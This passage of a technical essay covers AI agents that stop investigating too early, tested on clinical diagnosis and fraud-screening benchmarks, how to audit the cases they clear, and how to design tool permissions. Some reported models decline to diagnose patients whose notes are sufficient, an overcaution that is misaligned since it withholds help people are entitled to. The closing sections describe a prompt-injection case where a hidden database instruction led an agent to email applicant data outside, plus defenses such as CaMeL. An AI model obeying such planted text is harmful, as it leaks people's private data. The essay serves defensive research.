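| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

The largest gain came from getting Claude Opus 4.8 to answer cases. Without the harness, it left most of them unanswered. It rarely answered too early with or without the harness, so the gain has little to do with premature closure. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a milder version of the same problem. Part of the cause was that it could see all its earlier decisions to wait. In a test on 200 cases, hiding all but the last two of those decisions cut the share of cases it left unanswered from 39.5% to 1.0%.

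On the same 200 cases, removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points, while removing the library lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5. When Feng and colleagues tested the harness on questions that supply all the information at once, every model did better without the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.6% without it and 69.8% with it. The likely reason is that when no more evidence is available, a reviewer that asks for it can only replace an answer with a blank. A reviewer is worth having when it can send the case back for another look.

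The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain, because the models didn't behave consistently without the harness. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiment but in 49.6% in this comparison, and Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### When the agent orders the tests

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent gets further evidence only by asking for it. The simulation uses the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The agent starts with the triage record and the patient's own account. It orders examinations, ECGs, blood tests and scans one at a time, each at a listed price, and receives the patient's actual results. It decides when to stop and writes a diagnosis in its own words, which another model grades against the hospital's final diagnosis.

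Ten models each worked through 400 of these visits, and the best was right about half the time. In 139 of the visits, the patient had a condition that needed urgent treatment, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta. The models missed 24.5% to 45.3% of these conditions. Four emergency physicians in China tried the same task, though with translated records and an unfamiliar system. They missed 33.6% of the urgent conditions in the 307 cases that the researchers kept.

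One recurring mistake resembles the headache case. The agent sees a normal troponin result, rules out a heart problem and settles on something less serious. It never orders the CT scan that would show a clot or a torn aorta, because it no longer suspects either. Wu and colleagues print the record of a 55-year-old man with three weeks of chest pain on exertion. His troponin was normal twice and his chest X-ray was clear, but a $281 CT scan showed clots in every lobe of his lungs. An agent that stopped at the first troponin result would have missed the clots, even though the same blood sample gave a warning. His D-dimer, which can indicate clotting, was more than four times the normal limit.

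Agents also misread the information they have. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model failed again when it received the whole record at once, so choosing better tests could have fixed at most 55% of the failures. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how often an agent misses urgent conditions. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average score and spent the least, a median of $105 per visit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly lower and spent $374, but it missed fewer of the 139 urgent conditions (34, compared with 42).

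The simulation itself also limits which test results an agent can see, because it can return only those the original doctors obtained. They ordered a CT scan of the chest vessels in just 18.1% of visits. The answer key therefore has verification bias, and as with the key for the cryptocurrency incidents, an agent gets no credit for catching what the original investigators missed.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds that ran from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, the models requested information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, which contained genetic results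 needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were also more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69, although a stronger model may simply be better at both.

The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. On a standard scale for clinical reasoning, 91.1% of the graded explanations reached the level that earlier work had proposed for high quality. The reasoning in an explanation can be sound even when it uses only a quarter of the evidence.

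Braitsch and colleagues also report strong anchoring, but their data support a weaker claim. In 323 instances a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the final diagnosis wasn't fully correct. But of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct, 156 (50.8%) weren't fully correct by the end, mostly because the last round required a more exact subtype. Starting without a fully correct diagnosis therefore raised the chance of ending without one by about 15 percentage points. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but by their own counts, 65.6% of the diagnoses that started out wrong or partly right ended up not fully correct, and 49.2% of the correct ones stayed correct.

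### The second diagnosis

Patients often have more than one condition, so even a correct diagnosis can end the search too soon. In the CLIMB benchmark, a model interviews a simulated patient who has one to four conditions, asking up to 20 questions. None of the six models that Kesmen and colleagues tested named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews.

A closer test of this failure used GPT-5.6 and patients who had two equally severe conditions. The model was about twice as likely to find the condition whose symptoms came up first as the other one, although its instructions told it not to stop at one diagnosis. When the conversation opened with symptoms that both conditions share, the model found the second condition 51% of the time, up from 37%. Even then, it named both conditions only 32% of the time, compared with 27% otherwise.

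Making the model keep searching did not fix satisfaction of search here. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions with patients who had two conditions, it ended with an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses, and the extra questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. Its questions were also less informative than those of a simple decision tree. Requiring an agent to run more lookups may therefore achieve little if it still chooses them to fit its first idea.

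Missing evidence explains only part of the loss. When given the full record, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right two conditions in 10% of cases from one source and 24% from another, compared with 6% and 7% when it had to ask for information. For the first source, a basic statistical model recovered 79% to 99% of the complete sets from the same records, so GPT-5.6 had the information it needed to find the second condition but didn't use it.

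### Telling the model to be careful

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models not to stop too soon helps, using 1,048 patient notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms. The model can diagnose, ask for more information or decline to answer. A diagnosis ends the case, so the model never reads the remaining sections. Psychiatrists had marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified.

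Without instructions about caution, the models made most of their diagnoses too early, and those were less accurate than the ones they made on time. When told to ask for more information or decline if unsure, the models made fewer early diagnoses but failed to diagnose many patients whose notes contained enough information. The same tradeoff appeared when models received the complete note. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of these patients, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

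Handler and colleagues got a better result by encouraging caution, though on an easier task. They removed the correct answer from medical exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models picked one of the wrong answers about 70% of the time. A safety prompt reduced this to 48%, and four of the five models lost only about one point of accuracy on intact questions. The task was easier because the models had nothing to investigate and only had to notice that none of the options fitted.

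The same researchers also tested open-ended health questions, and those results are more relevant to cleared cases. The models answered too soon 73% to 96% of the time when a question lacked necessary context but showed no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% when it lacked context but suggested an emergency. So the models were least likely to ask for more information when nothing looked wrong, as was the case at first with both the three-week headache and the thief's $140 purchase.

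### A gate that held up

Giving low-risk cases less attention can still be a good policy if somebody measures what happens to them. A Swedish breast screening trial did this with about 106,000 women, and Gommers and colleagues report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026). The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which a risk score helped decide whether one radiologist or two would read each scan. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

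In cancer screening, an AI risk score can determine whether an exam gets a second reading. The score is then like an agent's earlier classification, and the second reading is like a tool the agent can't use after a low score. Because exams with low scores don't get the second reading, researchers can't tell from the cancers found at screening how many were missed this way. This problem is called verification bias.

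The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A growing tumor causes symptoms whatever score the AI gave it, so the gate couldn't hide these cases. They were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. But there was no sign that the gate was causing more cancers to be missed. With interval cancers counted as misses, screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms.

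This answers the circularity objection because the verdict didn't control the channel that the evidence came through, so the third condition for a self-confirming omission wasn't met. Some interval cancers occur under any system, but because assignment was random, the standard group provided a baseline for how many to expect with two readers. A low score also couldn't prevent the cancer it had failed to predict, so the result wasn't a self-fulfilling prediction. The gate was mild, since a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that it would be safe to let the AI clear scans alone.

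It doesn't isolate the effect of the gate either. Radiologists in the AI group had the AI's help in reading scans, which could have masked a loss from fewer second readings. Separating the two effects would require a trial in which both groups had the AI's help and only the number of readers differed.

Interval cancer counts also miss slow-growing tumors that cause no symptoms before the next screening. The published percentages imply that the AI group had about 29% more cancers found at screening, but only 12% fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumors might have become apparent years later, and some might never have caused harm. Following the women through later screenings would help distinguish the two.

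Interval cancers also show that screening missed a tumor only after it has had time to grow. That is soon enough to judge a screening policy, but too late to help the women whose cancers were missed. Giant cell arteritis may eventually become apparent too, but the patient with the headache could be blind by then.

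## How to detect what the gate hides

A builder can often find a self-confirming gate by diagramming the system before the agent handles any cases. Measuring how much the gate hides takes longer, because somebody has to examine cases the agent cleared.

### Drawing the loop

The drawing needs two kinds of arrow:

1. From each verdict to every lookup that it permits or bars.
2. From each lookup to every verdict that its result could change.

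The next step is to add any information the agent receives regardless of its classification. A loop of arrows may be a blind spot if nothing outside the loop provides the same evidence.

In the payments agent, an arrow runs from the label to the history lookup, because "suspicious" allows the lookup and "routine" blocks it. Another arrow runs back from the history to the label, because a new phone or a reset password could change "routine" to "suspicious", so the two arrows form a loop. The transaction record and a cardholder's dispute come from outside the loop, but neither provides the same evidence in time. A nightly search for shared devices would supply the missing outside evidence. Using a $500 limit to control access to the history would remove the loop, because the arrow to the history would then start from the amount instead of the label.

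Software can draw much of a workflow's graph of agents, routers and tools. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that developers fix this graph when they write the workflow, so a program can extract it from the source code. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,399 real agent programs and found 238 places where untrusted text could reach a powerful tool.

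*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that is closer to what the bank needs. To test whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human approval, the software deletes the approval steps from the graph and checks whether any path still leads to the tool. A builder could delete the "suspicious" branch from the payments agent in the same way and would find that no remaining path leads to the history.

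A drawing may not show whether a value such as "High priority" is an outside fact or the agent's own opinion, because the code may not reveal it. It also doesn't show when an agent is free to look at the history but chooses not to. A loop in the drawing does no harm if the history never contains anything useful, and the bank can find that out only by opening some histories.

### The arithmetic of an audit

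An *audit sample* is a set of cleared cases chosen at random and examined in full. It has to come from the cleared cases because checking flagged cases alone can't put any useful limit on the number of misses, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. For example, two banks could have identical flagged payments even though every cleared payment is honest at one and fraudulent at the other. Examining only the flagged payments would give the same data at both banks, and therefore the same estimate of missed fraud.

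Suppose the bank audits 5% of its 9,350 cleared payments, or about 468, and finds two frauds. Each represents 20 cleared payments, so the best estimate is 40 missed frauds. With 160 frauds caught, that gives a sensitivity of 80%. But an estimate based on only two frauds is imprecise. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance, the 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Multiplying by 20 gives between 5 and 145 missed frauds, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 97%.

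| Cleared payments audited | Misses found | Plausible total of misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 | 0 | 0 to 60 | 73% to 100% |
| 468 | 2 | 5 to 145 | 53% to 97% |
| 1,870 | 8 | 17 to 79 | 67% to 90% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 9 | 95% to 100% |

An interval this wide may still be enough for a decision. Under the earlier assumptions about the history's accuracy and a $500 loss per fraud, a lookup on a cleared payment is worth about 25 cents if there are 5 misses and about $7.30 if there are 145. If a lookup costs 10 cents, the bank should open the gate in either case. But a cost of $20 per false alarm would lower both values by about 40 cents, and even a 10-cent lookup might then not be worthwhile if there are only 5 misses. If a lookup costs $5, the bank needs a narrower interval to decide. It can get one by auditing 20% of payments once, or 5% for four months if the agent and the fraud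 stay much the same.

The rows with no misses use the *rule of three*. If a share p of the cleared cases are misses, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean audits the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 299 clean audits, and under 0.1% takes about 3,000. The payments agent would be very unlikely to pass the second test, since 3,000 audits of its cleared payments would find about 13 frauds.

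Even a miss rate under 0.1% may be poor when fraud is rare. If 0.129% of payments were fraudulent, as in the data that Sharma used, an agent with a miss rate just below 0.1% could be missing more than 70% of all fraud. The bank should therefore convert the miss rate into sensitivity before deciding whether the miss rate is low enough.

Cleverer methods of choosing what to audit can reduce this work only so far. To rule out ten or more misses among 9,350 payments with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about 2,420 audits, none of which finds a miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for any method that gives this guarantee wherever the misses lie. If the method always rules out ten or more misses when there are none, it must examine at least about 890 payments on average in that case, even if it uses earlier results to choose each payment.

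They also require the bank to settle on the agent before opening the audit results. If the bank finds two frauds, rewrites the agent's instructions to catch them and then tests the new agent on the same sample, the agent will look better than it is. The bank can still use the old sample to improve the agent, but it needs a fresh one to measure how well the improvement worked.

### Auditing doubtful cases more often

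A bank can usually guess where some of its misses are. It could audit a larger share of the payments that the agent only narrowly cleared, as long as it knows each payment's chance of selection and weights the results to account for it.

Suppose the tenth of cleared payments that a score rates most doubtful contains 36 of the 40 misses. The bank splits its 468 audits evenly between that tenth and the rest. Each doubtful payment then has a one in four chance of being audited, and each other payment has about one in 36. The audit should find about nine misses instead of two. The typical error in the estimated total (its standard deviation) falls from about 28 misses to about 16.

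The risk lies in the remaining nine-tenths. Each fraud found there counts as 36, so finding one roughly doubles the estimate, and the chance of finding at least one is about 11%. If the score is worthless and the doubtful tenth contains only four of the misses, the typical error rises to about 36, worse than with a plain random sample. The bank may also be tempted to stop auditing the rest because it finds so little there. A doubt score based on the transaction record would probably place the thief's $140 purchase among the least doubtful payments, so an audit that skipped them would never reach it.

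Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this kind of design at Amazon. In one dataset, the model got 0.44% of 342,035 cases wrong. With 500 audits, dividing the cases into groups and oversampling doubtful ones within each group gave about a sixth of the mean squared error of random sampling, so the typical error was about 40% as large. On a small breast-cancer dataset, oversampling by a poorly matched score did slightly worse than random sampling, but it did better than random sampling when the cases were first divided into groups.

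A bank that doesn't know where its agent errs can begin with a small audit of both flagged and cleared cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this approach for labels that an AI model assigned to LinkedIn records. The first 350 audits found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the second round of audits goes to unflagged records.

### Scanning children who had passed

A program in Uganda that screens schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease shows what an audit of cleared cases can reveal. The disease damages the heart valves, and antibiotics can slow it if doctors find it early. Nurses scan the children with handheld ultrasound devices, and normally only those who screen positive get a full scan from an expert, so the nurse's result determines who gets the more accurate test.

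Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, bypassed that gate for a random sample. The nurses screened 11,198 children over three months. All 522 who screened positive had the full scan, as did 3,301 of the 10,658 eligible children who screened negative, chosen at random within age groups. At least two members of an expert panel read each full scan without knowing the nurse's result, and a third settled disagreements.

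| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Screened positive, full scan | 98 | 405 |
| Screened negative, full scan | 24 | 3,275 |
| Screened negative, no full scan | Unknown | Unknown |

The table leaves out 21 children whose full scan found some other heart condition. Without the extra scans, the program would have known of only the 98 cases the nurses had flagged. Counting only children with a full scan gives a sensitivity of 80.3% (98 of 122). But fewer than a third of the children who screened negative had a full scan, and all 24 missed cases came from that group. Correcting for the children who weren't scanned lowered sensitivity to 60.0% (95% interval 46.6% to 73.5%) and raised specificity from 89.0% to 96.3%. The researchers had planned the study around a minimum acceptable sensitivity of 92%.

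The study filled in the missing diagnoses 70 times with a statistical model that took account of the screening result, age, sex, weight and school class, then combined the results, rather than using the Begg–Greenes correction. Scaling up the 24 misses instead gives about 56%. The difference is probably mostly because the sampled children were on average about a year older than the others who had screened negative.

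The extra scans also showed what kind of disease the nurses missed. Twenty of the 24 missed cases were at the earliest stage. Ten of the 24 affected only the aortic valve, compared with 18 of the 98 detected cases. The program can use these details to train nurses to look for specific kinds of disease, which it couldn't do with a sensitivity figure alone.

Rwebembera and colleagues stress that screening missed no advanced cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Finding no missed advanced cases among 3,299 children can't rule out around eight among the 7,357 who had no full scan, and the nurses detected only two advanced cases in the whole study.

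Nobody had recorded which nurse screened the children in the study who got no full scan, so the researchers couldn't correct the figures for individual nurses. Similarly, a bank couldn't correct its figures for individual versions of the agent if it didn't log which version cleared each payment.

### Four other tests

The bank can replay payments that the agent has cleared, this time with the history open, and count how many verdicts change. This directly tests whether the lookup could have changed the verdict, and it gives an answer within hours. If hardly any verdicts change, either the histories add little or the agent can't use them effectively.

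A changed verdict doesn't always mean the agent missed a fraud. Suppose again that 95% of frauds look fraudulent from the history, as do 2% of honest payments. If the agent follows the history, replaying 468 cleared payments will change about 11 verdicts. About nine of those changes will be wrong, so someone still has to investigate all 11 to find the real frauds.

The test also needs a control run with the history still closed, because Tsegai and colleagues found that agents sometimes change their answers without seeing any new record. The bank must also show the agent the history as it stood when the payment arrived. Today's version might include the cardholder's complaint, which would make the lookup seem more useful than it could have been. The Ugandan program couldn't have replayed its screenings because it didn't save the nurses' images.

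A replay can also remove evidence. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) takes files from closed accident and defect investigations, removes the evidence that justified the conclusion, and checks whether a model still closes the case. In a file about faulty side air bags, a model trained for this work left the case open without the key evidence. The same kind of model without that training closed it based only on the number of warranty claims. For the bank, this test would reveal an agent that reaches the same verdict with or without the relevant record, a problem that opening the gate wouldn't fix.

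**Planting cases.** The bank can plant payments it knows are fraudulent and see how many the agent flags. It doesn't have to wait for complaints or search thousands of honest payments for a few frauds. Planted cases can also test the whole process, including whether a flagged payment reaches an investigator.

But they measure performance only on the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to plant. If the bank copies frauds from its own files, it will copy from the 160 that the agent caught, and the agent will probably catch most of them again. Karasan (2026) ran into this limit in *The AI Disclosure Paradox* while searching company filings for passages about AI. Karasan checked the keyword search by inserting sentences that contained the listed keywords and confirming that the search retrieved them, but acknowledges that this couldn't show how much relevant text used other words. The bank would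 do better to use frauds that the agent cleared and cardholders later reported, cases from other banks, or attempts by people whose job is to get past the agent. A planted payment also needs a realistic device history, or the test won't show much about what opening the gate would achieve.

One method is to **track an outcome that the gate can't affect**. The Swedish mammography trial did this by counting cancers that appeared between screenings. The bank could count disputes about cleared payments, which would measure harm to real customers and cover kinds of fraud that nobody thought to plant. If the bank randomly assigns payments to an open or a closed gate, it can also compare the losses under each.

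However, disputes arrive slowly, miss some fraud, and are hard to interpret when there are few of them. Suppose 10,000 payments under one arrangement lead to 10 disputes, and 10,000 under another lead to 20. Even if the two arrangements were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The bank also has to make sure that the verdict doesn't itself affect whether a payment is disputed. If it texts cardholders only about flagged payments, those customers are more likely to notice a fraud, so a lack of disputes about cleared payments is weaker evidence that they were legitimate.

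The bank can search the logs for every verdict that the agent reached without a relevant lookup. A lookup that never happened leaves no entry, so the bank first needs a list of the records that a proper investigation of each kind of case should include. *From Evidence to Action* describes an agent that, after 21 lookups, submitted a daily compliance report, archived the receipt, created a deadline task and then called the tool that closes the filing. The log recorded the first three of these actions as successful. No log entry showed that the agent had never obtained the evidence it needed about the rules, but an evaluator found the gap.

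Log searches take little effort and can cover every case, but they find gaps in evidence, which aren't always errors. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, most alerts that the simpler agents closed without retrieving any record were harmless. Those agents missed 602 attacks, but they dismissed only 211 of them (35%) this way and had retrieved at least one record before dismissing the other 391. For the bank's enforced gate, the same search would return all 9,350 cleared payments, which the bank already knows about. The search is more useful when the agent stops voluntarily, because it can show which kinds of case the agent tends to close early.

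### When the auditors are wrong

The audit calculation assumes that auditors catch every fraud and never mistake an honest payment for one. When most audited payments are honest, such mistakes distort the result badly. If auditors wrongly label 2% of honest payments as fraud, a sample of 468 will produce about nine false frauds along with the two real ones. Multiplying the total by 20 then gives an estimated sensitivity of about 41% for the agent, when the true figure is 80%. A second auditor should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone multiplies the count.

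Auditors who see the agent's verdict may defer to it. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that a test's accuracy can look too high when the experts who decide the truth know the test's result, a problem researchers call *incorporation bias*. The usual remedy is to hide the verdict. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), for example, the human reviewer of 1,000 documents saw the source text but neither the AI's labels nor its reasons. At the bank, hiding the label won't be enough if auditors know their queue contains only cleared payments, but mixing in some flagged ones removes that clue.

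An AI assistant that helps review human labels can reintroduce the model's blind spots. In the study of company filings, a person first labeled 200 passages without seeing the model's answers. An AI-assisted review then changed 126 annotations across 68 of those passages. The changes may have improved the labels, but if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model under test, it will pull the labels toward that model's answers. Karasan notes that the reported intervals don't account for labeling errors.

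The bank can measure how careful its auditors are by slipping known frauds into the queue. If they catch 16 out of 20, their catch rate is about 80%, and the bank should raise its estimate of the misses accordingly. It would then need about 3,750 clean audits instead of 3,000 to show that the miss rate is under 0.1%, and more to allow for the uncertainty in a test with only 20 frauds.

Errors that the auditors share with the agent are harder to correct for. Suppose a security team had no answer key for ALERT-BENCH and investigated only the alerts that at least one of the five simpler designs escalated. Even if the team judged all of those correctly, the 26 attacks that all five designs missed would be left out of the count, and the best design would seem to catch 67% of attacks instead of 60%. The tools weren't the main problem, because AIDA used the same ones and missed only seven attacks.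 The five designs also used the same language model and often gave up after the same kind of empty search. An auditor who uses a similar agent to review cleared cases could easily repeat the original agent's mistakes.

Sometimes the error comes from the record itself. In Uganda, the researchers used better machines, an additional view of the heart and different readers instead of asking the nurses to repeat the handheld scan. If a bank audited cleared payments by opening the device history, it would find a thief who used a new phone but miss one who had taken over the cardholder's own phone, because that history would look normal to both the agent and the auditor. To find that fraud, the bank would have to ask the cardholder by some means other than that phone.

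## How to design permissions without the circularity

Builders restrict an agent's lookups to save money, shorten the tool list, protect privacy or keep out hostile text, and the right fix depends on the reason. A bank that restricted access to customer histories to save money can open some of them at random, but it needs a different fix if it isn't allowed to search customers' records without grounds.

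### When the lookup is expensive

The simplest fix is to add random selection to the permission rule. The agent can open the history if it labels the payment "suspicious" or if software randomly selects that payment as part of, say, 5% of the rest. An audit does the same thing afterwards, but this rule allows the lookup while the payment is still waiting, so it can stop fraud as well as count it.

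Software should make the draw, because agents explore too little on their own. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents chose which candidates to measure and spent most of their measurements on ones they had already tested. Even in the most exploratory setting, an agent tried about 11 different candidates on average, while two scripted rules tried 29 and 39. Prompts with more explanation reduced Claude Opus 4.7's exploration.

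The size of the share depends on what a caught miss is worth. In the apple-tasting example with one fraudulent kind of payment, checking a share q of T payments meant about qT fruitless lookups and 1/q missed frauds. With a price c for each lookup and a loss L for each missed fraud:

- Total cost = c × q × T + L / q
- The cost is lowest when q = √(L / (c × T))

T is the number of payments over which the discovery stays useful before thieves change their methods. If a lookup costs $5, a missed fraud costs $500 and a pattern lasts for 40,000 payments, the best share is 5%. If a missed fraud costs four times as much, the best share only doubles, to 10%.

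The share can also change with the number of mistakes the checks reveal. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses an older apple-tasting rule to decide when to check an automatic label with an expert. The chance of a check is √((m + 1) / t), where t is the number of checks so far and m is the number of mistakes they revealed. After 400 checks, the chance is 5% if they revealed no mistakes and 25% if they revealed 24. The method keeps a separate count for each kind of label, so common labels don't hide problems with rare ones. A bank could keep a separate count for each kind of payment.

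Random opening has a drawback. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, raising the share of random decisions from zero to 8% for nine months lowered the system's score by about 0.5%. The researchers didn't measure the effect on the cash finally collected.

A manager who sees hundreds of fruitless lookups for each fraud may reasonably ask why the bank doesn't use them on the most doubtful cleared payments. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) offers a compromise for insurers, who can learn the wrong pattern of fraud if they investigate only suspicious claims. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk of fraud. But if the bank opened 5% of cleared payments this way, a payment the model rated at a tenth of the average risk would have only a 0.5% chance of being opened. The thief's $140 purchase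 looked entirely ordinary, so the bank should also set a minimum chance for every payment.

The other way to save time is to run a quick, limited version of the lookup on every case. Reading a full history may take an analyst ten minutes, but a database query can check in a fraction of a second whether a phone is new to the account. A quick check finds only what its designer thought to look for, so the bank still needs the random draw.

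Sometimes an easy way to check a classification is to wait for the outcome. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes trading software that records what the market did after it rejected a trade, instead of guessing from the trades it accepted. The bank could check a month later whether the phones used for payments it cleared have turned up in confirmed frauds. That would be too late to save the money, but the check doesn't depend on the agent's label.

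### When the agent has too many tools

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, found that lengthening the tool list raised the share of requests on which the model called no tool from 8% to 19%. A builder can shorten the list without barring any tool by keeping a search function available throughout the task. Li and colleagues built a gateway that an agent can query repeatedly. With thousands of tools in the catalog, the 15 best matches included 98% of the relevant ones, and the agent used about a twenty-fourth as many tokens.

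A search can still fail if the agent and the catalog use different words. When Li and colleagues rewrote queries using knowledge of the field, recommendation accuracy rose from 80.8% to 99.7%. Anthropic's search function matches queries against the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, so a tool described as "shows whether a payment came from a phone new to the account" is easier to find than one described as "device service 2".

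The main objection is that an agent won't search once it has classified a case as settled. Liu and colleagues saw agents leave most relevant skills unopened when the list was long, although nothing stopped them from looking. The builder should therefore keep the most important corrective lookup always loaded. Frequency of use is the wrong test for choosing that lookup, although Anthropic advises keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded. An agent that clears 93.5% of payments without opening the history will rarely use the history tool, even though that tool is the most likely to change its decision.

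A manager agent that calls specialists as tools solves a different part of the problem, because it can consult a second specialist when the first finds nothing. This requires more model calls, and OpenAI warns that splitting work among agents too early adds prompts, traces and approval steps without necessarily improving the result.

Dividing work among agents also gives hostile text a new route. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a manager agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The manager and the database agent were protected and ignored it. But the manager pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the data to the outside address. The researchers fixed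 this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

### When the record is private

The agent often needs only one fact from a customer's record. Software can read the record and answer a narrow question, such as whether this phone has been used to pay from more than three accounts in the past week. The agent gets a "yes" or "no" and never sees the customer's devices, locations or login times.

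Somebody has to choose the question in advance, so fraud that shows up elsewhere in the history will go unnoticed. Narrow answers also reveal more when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough, in principle, to tell a million customers apart, so the software should limit how many questions an agent can ask about one person. Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for one example design, that somebody who sees the contents of refused requests can learn about the private notes behind them, while seeing only which tool the software refused is harmless.

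Someone who objects in principle to searching customers without suspicion may also object to the narrow question, since the bank asks it about everybody. The bank can instead base access on an outside fact that gives some grounds for suspicion. For example, it could open the history whenever somebody has reset the account's password in the past two days. The account system records the reset however the agent classifies the payment, and this rule would have opened the history behind the $140 purchase. The rule would miss thieves who don't reset the password, but the bank would know about that gap and could decide whether to accept it.

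### When the record may contain hostile text

A separate model with no tools can read the untrusted text. It returns only a number, a date, yes or no, or an option from a fixed list, and the agent that can act receives nothing else. An instruction such as "refund and close" doesn't fit any of these forms.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested such a reader on three tasks in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested two stricter designs, CapLite and CaMeL, on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In both designs, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. CapLite then lets the model look things up freely. CaMeL, developed by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, has the model write a program from the user's request and also fixes the possible lookups in advance. The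 table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Tasks | Without the defense | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-form answers (Jacob and colleagues) | Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Fixed-form answers | Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixed-form answers | Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| CapLite (Xu and colleagues) | Office work, chat, banking, travel | 59.4% | 28.1% |
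| CaMeL, tested by Xu and colleagues | Office work, chat, banking, travel | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The fixed-form reader had no drawback where a few facts were enough. For shopping, it reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for relevance. Reducing a bug report to a file number, some line numbers and a category loses much more, because the reporter's explanation often matters. Fraud investigation probably falls between the two, since a fixed form can record that a phone is new to the account but may not capture a customer's explanation of a complicated dispute.

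Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made the reader more flexible in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* by letting the agent write its own questions. The agent sees a web page with placeholders in place of comments, reviews and other untrusted text. It picks a placeholder, asks a question about the hidden text and chooses the form of the answer. On 100 tasks across ten test websites, three agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the defense, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agents couldn't answer questions such as what new feature someone was requesting. They recovered their full performance when the reader could return text that the user had approved.

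Separation reduces performance more when the agent has to plan all its lookups before reading anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen data, when it could no longer add one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write an average of 40 branches per task to prepare for what the screen might show, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Even so, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

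This kind of planning has the same weakness as the payments gate, and it is common. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 34 of 41 published defenses can't handle tasks in which text the agent reads determines the next step.

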